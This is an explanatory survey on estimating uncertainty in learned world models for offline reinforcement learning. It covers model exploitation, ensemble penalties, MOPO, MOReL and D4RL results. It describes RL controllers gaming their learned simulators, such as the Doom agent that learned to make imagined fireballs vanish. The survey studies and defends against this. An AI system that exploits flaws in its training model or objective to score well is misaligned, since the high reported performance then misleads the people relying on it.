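# Uncertainty estimation in learned world models without ensembles, and when offline policy optimisation can trust them

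## How a policy learns to exploit errors in a learned model

A world model, or dynamics model, is a learned function that takes an environment's current state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. This is the narrow sense of the term, common in reinforcement learning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a looser sense that covers almost any general-purpose learned simulator.

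Engineers train controllers inside learned models because experiments on the real system are often slow, expensive or dangerous. But training favours whatever behaviour scores well in the model, and some behaviour scores well only because the model is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation. It is worst when the controller learns only from recorded data, because no trial in the real environment exposes the mistake. The usual defence is to train several models and distrust predictions on which they disagree. This multiplies the computation required, so some researchers have looked for ways to detect unreliable predictions with a single model.

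### Training a policy on imagined experience

Reinforcement learning treats control as a loop. At each step, the environment is in some state (for a walking robot, the angles and velocities of its joints) and the controller picks an action (torques for the motors). The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ just below 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, or 100 when γ is 0.99. A value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. If it also takes the first action as an input, it is called a Q-function.

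A world model is trained by supervised learning on recorded transitions, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The model predicts the reward and next state from the current state and action, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the prediction error. Some models output a single next state, while others output a probability distribution to sample from, which lets them represent randomness in the environment.

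After that, the model replaces the environment. The training program picks a starting state from the recordings, the policy chooses an action, and the model predicts the next state and reward. The predicted state then becomes the next input. The resulting sequence is an imagined rollout, and its number of steps is the rollout horizon. A full-horizon rollout lasts a whole episode, but many methods stop much earlier and estimate the remaining return with a learned value function, which adds its own errors. The training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with higher imagined returns and repeats the process many times. A controller can also use the model at decision time to compare candidate action sequences. In both cases, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models*.

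When observations are images, many world models predict a latent state, a learned compressed description of what the agent has observed. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of Dreamer, the best-known family of these models. An encoder turns each image into a compact code, and a recurrent network keeps a memory of past codes and actions. A transition network predicts the next code from that memory alone, and a reward head (a small network attached to the latent state) predicts the reward. The policy and value function learn from imagined rollouts of 16 steps, which contain no images.

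That version keeps collecting fresh experience as it learns. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned purely from recordings to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). This is offline policy optimisation: training a policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions with no new interaction. Dreamer 4 shows that the approach can work on hard tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the policy no longer exploits model errors, since its training objective also holds the policy close to a copy that imitates the recordings.

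### Three causes of failure

A policy can perform very well in the learned model but fail in the real environment. Distribution shift, compounding error and selection by the optimiser all contribute, and it is useful to distinguish them because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the recordings and those the new policy visits. As *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the dynamics of an environment do not depend on the policy, but the states a policy visits do. Suppose every recording shows a robot walking slowly. If the new policy makes the robot run, the model has to make predictions for joint velocities that are absent from its training data. Such states and actions are out-of-distribution. A neural network still returns a prediction for them, but the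 prediction itself does not show that it is a guess.

Errors compound because the model takes its own predictions as input. Suppose the model is off by at most ε on any single step, and the real dynamics multiply the gap between two nearby states by at most L per step. If eₖ is the gap between the imagined and the real state after k steps, then eₖ₊₁ ≤ ε + L·eₖ, where ε bounds the new error and L·eₖ bounds the existing gap after one more step. If e₀ = 0, then eₖ is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹), a bound that *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for deterministic latent models.

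With L = 1.2, a single error of 0.01 that grows 20% a step reaches 0.01 × 1.2²⁰, or about 0.38, after 20 steps. If the model also adds a new error of 0.01 at every step, the bound is about 1.87, nearly 190 times the one-step error. With L = 0.8, the same sum never passes 0.05. The damage therefore depends heavily on the environment, and *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) treats growth factors above 1 as the norm in chaotic systems and in manipulation tasks with a lot of contact. Shorter rollouts and more cautious planning help, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no current remedy eliminates the problem. The bound also assumes that ε holds at every state the rollout reaches, and distribution shift breaks that assumption.

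Choosing the policy with the highest estimated return tends to select one whose return the model overestimates, even if the model's errors average to zero. Suppose 100 policies all have a true return of 50, and the model's estimates of those returns have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected policy appears to score about 75. Its true return is still 50, and the other 25 points are model error. The overestimate grows with the number of policies compared. With 10,000 such policies, the selected one appears to score about 88.

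Some real policies are better than others, and similar policies share errors, so there are fewer independent draws than policies. But policy training searches a continuous range of policies rather than a list of a hundred, and the errors tend to be largest where data are thin. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) states that, in the offline setting, a policy trained to maximise a value function learns to exploit the largest errors in that function.

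These causes also reinforce each other. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes how optimisation drives a policy towards out-of-distribution states and actions where the model wrongly predicts higher returns. Low prediction error on held-out recordings is therefore weak evidence that the model will be accurate where the new policy goes, because the held-out states come from the old policy and no search has selected them for high predicted returns.

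### An agent that cheated in its own model of Doom

The standard early example comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which uses a scenario from the shooter game Doom where the agent must dodge fireballs that monsters throw from the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

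*World Models* recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. It trained a second, recurrent network to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent dies. It then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters in the game simulated by the second network, using an evolutionary search for the longest survival time.

In early runs, the search found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in Doom itself. Such tricks were easy to find because the controller's inputs included the recurrent network's hidden state, so the search could find actions that directly manipulated the model's internals.

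Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model more random. The recurrent network outputs a mixture of several possible next states, and a temperature setting controls how widely sampling spreads over them. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tried it in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
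| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller was almost perfect in imagination and no better than random play in reality. At that setting, the sampled future almost never jumps to the branch of the mixture in which a fireball forms, so the imagined monsters rarely shoot whatever the agent does, and any controller would look nearly perfect. This result therefore doesn't really show a search finding a weakness in the model, and the vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation.

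At 1.15, the controller instead did better in the real game than in the model. Random sampling disrupts exploits that rely on a precise chain of predictions, leaving behaviour that works across many versions of the game. At 1.30, the extra noise made the imagined game so hard that the controller learned less.

The temperature doesn't measure uncertainty, because it is a single number that adds the same kind of noise to situations the recordings cover well and to situations they never contain. Worse for offline use, the only way to learn that 1.15 was the right setting was to play the real game at each temperature. The spreads in the table show variation between games, not between repeated training runs, so the exact optimum deserves little weight, but the tenfold gap at low temperature is too large for variation between runs to matter.

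### How general the problem is

A more accurate model of Doom would close that particular loophole, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some loophole nearly always remains. It defines a learned model as exploitable if there are two policies such that one has the higher expected return in reality and the other has the higher expected return in the model. In environments with finitely many states and actions, a learned model is exploitable on any policy set containing a continuous region of policies, unless the model ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or all of them have the same expected return in either the model or reality. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

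The swap may involve a trivial difference in return, and the proof does not imply that training will end at the misranked policy. A second result in the same paper limits the size of the swap. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces on any single step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.01, the formula rules out swaps worth more than one unit of return in both the model and the real environment if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most 11 steps. At an effective horizon of 100 steps, it rules out only swaps worth more than about 50, which is half the largest possible return.

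Even this is generous for offline learning, because δ is a worst case over every state and action, including those with no recordings, where the model may be entirely wrong. As δ approaches 1, the safe horizon shrinks to little more than a single step. A useful guarantee would require identifying where the model is accurate and keeping the policy there, and researchers use uncertainty estimates for this purpose.

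### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the ensemble method

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as whether a Doom monster fires on this step. More data can help a model estimate the odds, but it can't remove the randomness. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. For example, if every recording of a robot comes from a dry floor, it is uncertain how the robot will move on ice, and recordings on ice would reduce that uncertainty.

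A policy can reasonably average over aleatoric uncertainty if the model has learned that randomness correctly, and avoiding all of it would rule out good actions. Where epistemic uncertainty is high, however, the predicted return may be wrong. A model that outputs a probability distribution mostly expresses aleatoric uncertainty, because it is trained to match the spread of outcomes in the recorded data. Far from that data, the spread it predicts is as much an extrapolation as the mean.

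Ensemble disagreement is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The method trains several models on the same data from different random initial weights. Their disagreement about a given state and action is the spread of their predictions, for instance the standard deviation. In principle each model should also get its own resampled version of the dataset, but Levine and colleagues report that earlier work found little benefit from this, and that different initial weights are enough to make the models differ.

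Suppose five models predict a joint's next velocity as 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. For an unfamiliar action, the same models might predict 0.5, 1.4, 2.2, 3.1 and 3.8, each with similar confidence to before, and the standard deviation rises to about 1.17. The predictions spread out because the models have to agree only where the data determine the answer, and each extrapolates differently elsewhere. Training can then subtract an uncertainty penalty from the imagined reward, or end the rollout when disagreement gets too high.

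However, models with the same architecture and the same data can all be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Levine and colleagues caution that ensemble disagreement is not guaranteed to be a consistent estimate of model error. They also argue that offline learning needs a better uncertainty estimate than exploration does. An agent that explores can visit some bad states as long as good behaviour remains among the options it tries, but an offline policy needs an estimate of how far it can trust each prediction. An estimate that is too high keeps the policy from learning much, while one that is too low lets it exploit the model's errors again. An optimiser that maximises reward minus a penalty will also select for errors in the penalty, favouring states and actions where the predicted reward is too high and the penalty happens to be too small.

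Five models also take roughly five times the training compute and memory of one, and they must make five predictions at every imagined step if training needs an uncertainty estimate at each step. This hardly matters for a small network that simulates a few joints. But Dreamer 4 has about two billion parameters, and Hafner and colleagues trained it on between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU chips. Few groups could afford to do that once, let alone five times. In latent models, separately trained encoders also produce different codes for the same image, so their predicted latent states are not directly comparable. An ensemble therefore has to share an encoder or compare something other than latent states.

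These drawbacks explain the interest in substituting a readout from a single model, where a readout is any number computed from a model and used as its uncertainty signal. Uncertainty estimates are also needed for more than penalties. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) repair a world model by asking for human preferences between imagined rollouts, but they found that the basic version of this method needed a very large number of comparisons. Their improved version uses epistemic uncertainty to focus the repair where the model is most exploitable, so it also depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate.

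### The D4RL tasks and their score

Most comparisons between offline methods use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tasks and recordings. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator for testing the finished policy. In the three most common tasks, a simulated body has to move forward on one leg (Hopper) or two (HalfCheetah and Walker2d). Harder tasks include AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze and earns a reward only at the goal, and Adroit, in which a robot hand uses a hammer or opens a door.

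The datasets for the three locomotion tasks are named for the quality of the behaviour they record. "Random" data come from an untrained policy. "Medium" data come from a policy whose training stopped early, and "medium-replay" data are everything collected while training a policy to that level. "Medium-expert" data mix expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts. The choice of dataset changes the problem considerably. Recordings of a single partly trained policy cover a narrow range of states, which a new policy quickly leaves. With broader data, fewer actions are out-of-distribution.

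A D4RL score rescales the return so that a random policy gets 0 and a reference policy gets 100. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the reference policy. A policy with a return of 6,000 scores 100 × (6,000 + 280.18) / (12,135 + 280.18), or about 50.6, and one point is worth about 124 units of return. On the movement tasks, the reference policy is a trained agent, so a better policy can score above 100. In AntMaze, 100 stands for an estimate of the highest achievable score.

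Two features of D4RL matter for judging uncertainty signals. Researchers can tune a method's settings by testing policies in the simulator, which a true offline user could not do, so Fu and colleagues set some tasks aside for tuning and others for the final evaluation. They also list randomness in the environment among the properties that their tasks do not explore in depth. A signal that does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty may therefore do little harm on D4RL but could still fail badly in an environment with real randomness.

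## What the MOPO penalty guarantees and what it assumes

An uncertainty penalty protects a policy only if it is large where the model is badly wrong. In *MOPO* (model-based offline policy optimisation), Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) worked out how large the penalty must be to guarantee a minimum real return, and turned the result into a method that many later papers modify. MOPO builds on MBPO, an existing method that trains a policy on short imagined rollouts, by subtracting a penalty from the reward.

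### From one-step errors to a gap in return

Take any policy, and let V be its value function in the real environment. When the policy takes action a in state s, the model predicts one distribution over next states and the real environment follows another. The difference matters to the policy only if it changes the value of where it ends up:

G(s, a) = (average of V over the model's next states) − (average of V over the real next states)

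Yu and colleagues go from one step to a whole episode by using rollouts that are partly imagined and partly real. Let Wⱼ be the expected return if the first j transitions come from the model and later ones from the real environment. W₀ is the real return, and Wⱼ approaches the imagined return as j grows.

Compare Wⱼ with Wⱼ₊₁. Both follow the model until the policy acts in state sⱼ. The next transition is real in Wⱼ and imagined in Wⱼ₊₁, and from there both continue in the real environment. They therefore differ only by the value error of a single transition, discounted to the start of the episode:

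Wⱼ₊₁ − Wⱼ = γʲ⁺¹ E[G(sⱼ, aⱼ)]

Here E is the average over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the model. Adding up these differences for every j cancels all the intermediate terms and leaves

imagined return − real return = γE[G(s₀, a₀)] + γ²E[G(s₁, a₁)] + γ³E[G(s₂, a₂)] + …

This identity is exact if the model and the environment have the same reward function. If the model also learns the reward, the same argument works with the reward treated as part of the next state. With γ = 0.99, a model whose predicted next states are always worth 0.5 more than the real ones overstates the return by 0.5 × 0.99/0.01, or 49.5.

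The identity contains no separate term for compounding error. Each G measures the one-step error from a state the imagined rollout has reached, and compounding affects the result through which states those are. Errors that don't change the value of the next state contribute nothing, however large they look.

### A penalty that covers the error

Nobody can compute G offline, because it depends on the real transitions and the true value function. Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. One derivation assumes that rewards lie between 0 and r_max, so V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). If the model moves some share of the probability to the wrong next states, the average of V changes by at most that share, called the total variation distance, times r_max/(1 − γ).

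Another option is to assume that V changes by at most some constant L per unit of distance between states. If the model and the environment are both deterministic, |G| is then at most L times the distance between the predicted and the real next state. This bound depends on the size of the prediction error, but Yu and colleagues concede that the assumption about V generally cannot be verified.

Both versions have the form |G(s, a)| ≤ c·d(s, a), where d is the model's one-step error and c converts it into return. An admissible error estimator is a function u for which u(s, a) ≥ d(s, a) at every state and action. It can overstate the model's error but never understate it. If λ = γc and the penalised reward is r̃ = r − λu, then λu is at least as large as γG at every step, so

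real return ≥ E[r̃(s₀, a₀)] + γE[r̃(s₁, a₁)] + γ²E[r̃(s₂, a₂)] + …

The right-hand side is the policy's return in the penalised model, which is never higher than its return in the real environment. This holds for every policy at once, including the one the optimiser picks, so a longer search cannot find a policy whose penalised return exceeds its real return.

A second theorem limits how much real return MOPO can lose through this caution. Let ε(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that a policy π accumulates in the model. For any policy π, the policy that MOPO selects has a real return no more than 2λε(π) below π's. The factor of two arises because the penalty lowers π's score by λε(π), and the model may already have underestimated π's return by up to the same amount. MOPO should therefore do about as well as the best policy that stays where u is small. Yu and colleagues expect the policy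 that collected the data to stay in that region.

Admissibility alone is a weak requirement. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so u = 1 everywhere is admissible. In a task that never ends, this subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so optimisation produces the same policy as it would with no penalty. The lower bound still holds, but it is too low to be useful. A good estimator must also give small values where the model is accurate.

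Even a perfect estimate of total variation gives a harsh penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and λ is 99. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability on a step, the penalty for that step is 0.99, almost the largest reward available.

### An example with two actions

Suppose a policy chooses once between two actions. The familiar action has a predicted reward of 1.0, which is correct, and an uncertainty of 0.1. The unfamiliar action has a predicted reward of 1.6 and an uncertainty of 0.5, but its true reward is 0.4.

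| Setting | Familiar action's score | Unfamiliar action's score | Choice | Real reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 1.0 | 1.6 | Unfamiliar | 0.4 |
| λ = 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Unfamiliar | 0.4 |
| λ = 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Familiar | 1.0 |
| λ = 2, unfamiliar action's uncertainty misread as 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | Unfamiliar | 0.4 |

The policy's choice switches once λ exceeds 1.5. But the penalised score is a true lower bound only if λ is at least 2.4, because the model overstates the unfamiliar action's reward by 1.2 and its uncertainty about that action is only 0.5. Between those two values, the policy chooses correctly even though the guarantee fails. A penalty can therefore work by ranking actions correctly, even if it understates the error. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, also treats putting errors in order and estimating their size as separate tasks.

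In the last row, both actions have the same uncertainty, so no value of λ changes the choice. Raising λ can correct a penalty that is too small everywhere, but not an error that is missing from the uncertainty estimate.

A high λ can also rule out good actions. If the unfamiliar action really had been worth 1.6, λ = 2 would still have ruled it out. The same trade-off appears in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026), which trained policies for a simulated robot at several values of λ. Higher values narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward but lowered the imagined reward.

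### What MOPO actually computes

The proof requires an "error oracle", as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it. MOPO does not have one, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees".

MOPO trains seven networks and keeps the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. Each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward. At every imagined step, MOPO picks one network at random and samples from its prediction. To compute the penalty, it combines each network's standard deviations into a single number, takes the largest in the ensemble, and multiplies it by λ.

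MOPO's uncertainty estimate is different from ensemble disagreement. In the earlier example, five models facing an unfamiliar action disagreed by about 1.17, but if each had predicted a standard deviation of 0.1, MOPO's uncertainty would be only 0.1. The predicted spread is nominally aleatoric, although Yu and colleagues wanted an estimator that captured both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted such penalties as aleatoric, epistemic or both. The D4RL locomotion tasks are deterministic, so a large predicted spread there probably reflects a poor fit. A single network can also predict a spread, so predicted variance is an obvious candidate for a single-model uncertainty signal.

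Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often penalties cover the error in the one-step value target. This error is close to γG but uses the learned value function in place of the true one. Across 12 D4RL tasks, MOPO's penalty was large enough in only 1% to 14% of cases, depending on the task.

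The measured error is not exactly the distance in MOPO's theorem, so this doesn't strictly disprove admissibility. But MOPO still averaged 67.6 on the same 12 tasks, and the guarantee is unlikely to explain that score when its condition fails this often. How well the penalty ranks errors may matter more. Two other methods in the comparison penalise uncertainty about the value of the next state. Their penalties covered the error more often in most tasks, and both methods averaged about 80, but they also differ from MOPO in other ways.

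Later work has mostly left this gap open. *SUMO* (2024) restates MOPO's theorem for a new estimator but assumes that the estimator is admissible. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest predicted standard deviation as established practice.

MOPO departs from its theory in two more ways. First, Yu and colleagues tune λ. On D4RL, they mostly tried values of 1 and 5 for both λ and the rollout horizon, and reported the combination with the best final performance, which can't be identified from recorded data alone. Second, the theorem concerns the return over a whole imagined episode, but most of their rollouts lasted one or five steps, and a learned value function estimated the rest of the return. This can fail even if the true dynamics replace the learned model.

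### Removing the penalty and the ensemble

On the 12 D4RL tasks in the original paper, MOPO averages 36.7 and MBPO, which has no penalty, averages 23.5. MOPO does better on every task except Hopper with medium-expert data, where it scores 23.7, MBPO scores 56.0 and simple imitation of the recorded data scores 111.9. This result is hard to reconcile with the expectation that MOPO should at least match the behaviour in the data, though it doesn't strictly violate the theorem, because imitation can beat the average of a mixed dataset.

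Yu and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed on four tasks. Two use D4RL's medium-replay data. The other two reuse data recorded for a different goal. HalfCheetah has to jump while running, using data from ordinary running, and a four-legged "ant" has to run at a 30-degree angle, using data from running straight ahead. The table shows average returns, with standard deviations across three runs for the MBPO rows and six for the others.

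| Method | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-replay | HalfCheetah jump | Ant at an angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOPO | 6406 ± 35 | 1916 ± 611 | 4017 ± 144 | 2531 ± 137 |
| MOPO with ensemble disagreement as the penalty | 6449 ± 115 | 1924 ± 752 | 3577 ± 461 | 2256 ± 288 |
| MOPO with the true prediction error as the penalty | 6984 ± 148 | – | 3819 ± 136 | – |
| MOPO without a penalty | 6409 ± 429 | 1421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5625 | 19 ± 49 |
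| MBPO | 5598 ± 1285 | 1022 ± 586 | 2971 ± 1262 | 14 ± 65 |
| MBPO with a single network | 2247 ± 581 | 500 ± 34 | −69 ± 1936 | −720 ± 728 |

Removing the penalty doesn't change the average return on HalfCheetah with medium-replay data. On the ant task, removing it lowers the return by far more than noise could explain. The effect is less clear on the jumping task. Yu and colleagues describe MBPO as essentially MOPO without the penalty, yet MBPO averages 2,971 on that task and MOPO without the penalty averages −981, with enormous variation between runs.

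Having an uncertainty signal mattered more than which one was used. Predicted standard deviation and ensemble disagreement performed about equally on the D4RL tasks, and predicted standard deviation had a modest lead on the other two. Using the average predicted standard deviation instead of the largest gave almost the same return on the jumping task. The true prediction error, available only because the experiment had a simulator, did better on one of the two tasks where Yu and colleagues could test it and slightly worse on the other. Either the ordinary estimate was already good enough on these tasks, or something else was limiting the policy's performance.

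In the last row, which matters most for single-model methods, going from an ensemble to one network without any penalty cuts the HalfCheetah return from 5,598 to 2,247. So the ensemble helps even when nobody uses it to measure uncertainty. A likely reason is that switching networks at random makes it harder for a policy to exploit any one network's errors, much as random sampling made it harder for the Doom agent to exploit its model. A method with one model loses this benefit along with the disagreement signal. Yu and colleagues did not test a single network with a penalty, so their results don't show whether a good penalty could make up for the loss.

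The two new-goal tasks also test exploitation less than they seem to, because their imagined rollouts used random actions rather than the policy's own. The policy could still learn from model errors in the rollouts, but it didn't steer the rollouts towards them. A penalty also can't replace missing data. When the ant had to run at 60 degrees, MOPO's average return was 841, while the best recorded episode scored 1,954 on the new goal. At 90 degrees, MOPO's average return was negative.

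### Ending the rollout instead

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharp cut-off, dividing state-action pairs into known ones, where the model's total variation error is guaranteed to be at most α, and unknown ones. An unknown pair sends the imagined rollout into an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. In the two-action example, a threshold of 0.3 would rule out the unfamiliar action. If that action's uncertainty were wrongly estimated as 0.1, the policy would collect the full imagined reward of 1.6.

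MOReL's theorem also limits how far the pessimistic model can overstate a policy's return. If the start states are known and rewards lie between −R and R, the limit is 2γRα/(1 − γ)², where α is the maximum model error on known actions. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the limit is 198, which is close to the largest possible difference between two returns, 200. Reducing the limit to about 2 would require an α of at most 0.0001.

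The pessimistic model may undervalue a good policy by up to 2Rγᵀ/(1 − γ), on top of the effect of α, where T is the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair. With the same numbers, this is about 73 when T is 100 and 1.3 when T is 500. Under MOPO's softer penalty, a policy can pass briefly through uncertain states and come back. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches by applying a graded penalty inside the trusted region and ending the rollout outside it.

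In practice, MOReL can't measure total variation either. It trains four models and treats an action as unknown when any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold, which also has to be tuned. Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with the same training procedure without the threshold. Policies trained without it often did well at first, but on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d their real performance could fall sharply after a few hundred updates, a pattern consistent with model exploitation. MOReL's performance stayed stable, and its return in the pessimistic model never rose far above its real return, which is more direct evidence against exploitation than a high final score.

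Kidambi and colleagues also report a D4RL average of 64.4 for MOReL, compared with 36.6 for MOPO, but this doesn't show that a hard stop is better. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) points out that MOReL used a newer version of the datasets with better Hopper recordings. In the comparison by Akgül and colleagues, MOPO averages 67.6 on that version, although with a different implementation. Lu and colleagues also found that MOReL's released code lacks the HALT state and uses a hand-written reward function instead of the learned one described in the MOReL paper.

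### Comparing penalties under exploitation

Lu and colleagues compared six penalties that all use the same kind of ensemble. Two were the penalties from MOPO and MOReL. Another two were the ensemble's overall variance, which is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means, and its square root, the ensemble standard deviation. The last two were the variance in the likelihood the models assign to a sampled next state, and a measure of how far one model's predicted distribution is from that of the others.

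In one experiment, Lu and colleagues trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured the errors on data collected by other policies. In the other, they reproduced model exploitation by training policies in the model without a penalty and keeping the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They reset the simulator to each imagined state, applied the same action and compared the simulator's next state with the model's prediction. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and squared error, which is 1 if both put the steps in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

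| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between two predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
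| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| One model against the others | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The four best penalties perform similarly, and MOPO's penalty, which ignores disagreement, is only slightly worse. But on HalfCheetah, all four become clearly worse at ranking the model's errors once a policy has learned to exploit those errors. A test on ordinary recorded data would have missed this drop. Hopper does not show it, so the effect depends on the environment, and two simulated environments are too few to show how common it is.

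The median error rose with the number of steps, but the error in single rollouts tended to spike suddenly and then fall again. When the largest 10% of errors counted as spikes, the best four penalties were higher at a randomly chosen spike than at a randomly chosen other step about 90% of the time. The largest 1% were harder to isolate. Average precision, a measure of how many alarms are correct, was at most 0.27, compared with about 0.01 for random alarms. The same penalties were worse at detecting states and actions far from the recorded data. Some distant states are easy to predict, so detecting distance from the data is a different task from detecting model error.

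No single ensemble size was best in every case. Adding models also changes the scale of any penalty that takes a maximum, because more models give more chances of an extreme value, so λ needs retuning. The scale of the ensemble standard deviation was much more stable.

The results depend heavily on the settings. Lu and colleagues ran an automated search over the type of penalty, λ, the rollout horizon and the number of models. The settings it found raised the average D4RL score to 65.2, from 34.2 in their own run of MOPO. Across the 12 tasks, the search chose horizons of 5 to 47 steps and values of λ from 0.21 to 39, and on nine tasks it chose the ensemble standard deviation or variance as the penalty. On Hopper with medium-expert data, it kept MOPO's type of penalty but used 12 models, a λ of 39 and 43-step rollouts, and the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. A new signal tested at one λ and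 one horizon may therefore look better or worse than an old one only because of those settings.

This search took about 200 GPU-hours per dataset and relied on testing policies in the simulator. Lu and colleagues also tried a setup closer to real offline use. It used the ensemble standard deviation of ten models, 20-step rollouts and a rule that adjusts λ automatically, all unchanged across the 12 tasks. The average score was 49.0, still well above MOPO with settings tuned for each task. A single-model signal's lower compute would be a clear advantage only if the signal matched that score under similar restrictions and ranked errors about as well when a policy is exploiting the model.

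## What happens when the learned model is replaced by the true dynamics

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) used the simulator itself as the model, and the policy lost more than 80% of its score on five of nine tasks. This contradicts what MOPO's bound implies. The bound treats model error as the only reason for imagined and real returns to differ, so a perfect model would need no penalty, and a policy trained in it should do at least as well as one trained in a flawed model. Uncertainty penalties must therefore do something besides compensating for model error.

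### The experiment

Like MOPO, most later penalty methods train the policy and its Q-functions on a mix of short imagined rollouts and recorded transitions. Sims and colleagues kept the rollouts short and changed only the source of the next states and rewards, from the learned model to the true dynamics.

The D4RL locomotion tasks are deterministic, so a perfect model of them predicts no spread, and copies of it make identical predictions. Using the true dynamics therefore removes the penalties from MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE (a strong 2023 method that penalises disagreement about the value of the next state). The three methods become the same, and one run can represent them all. In a stochastic environment, a correct model would still predict a spread, and MOPO would still subtract a penalty.

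The table gives D4RL scores, averaged over six training runs. The last two columns are for RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Task and data | MOBILE, learned model | Any penalty method, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
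| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

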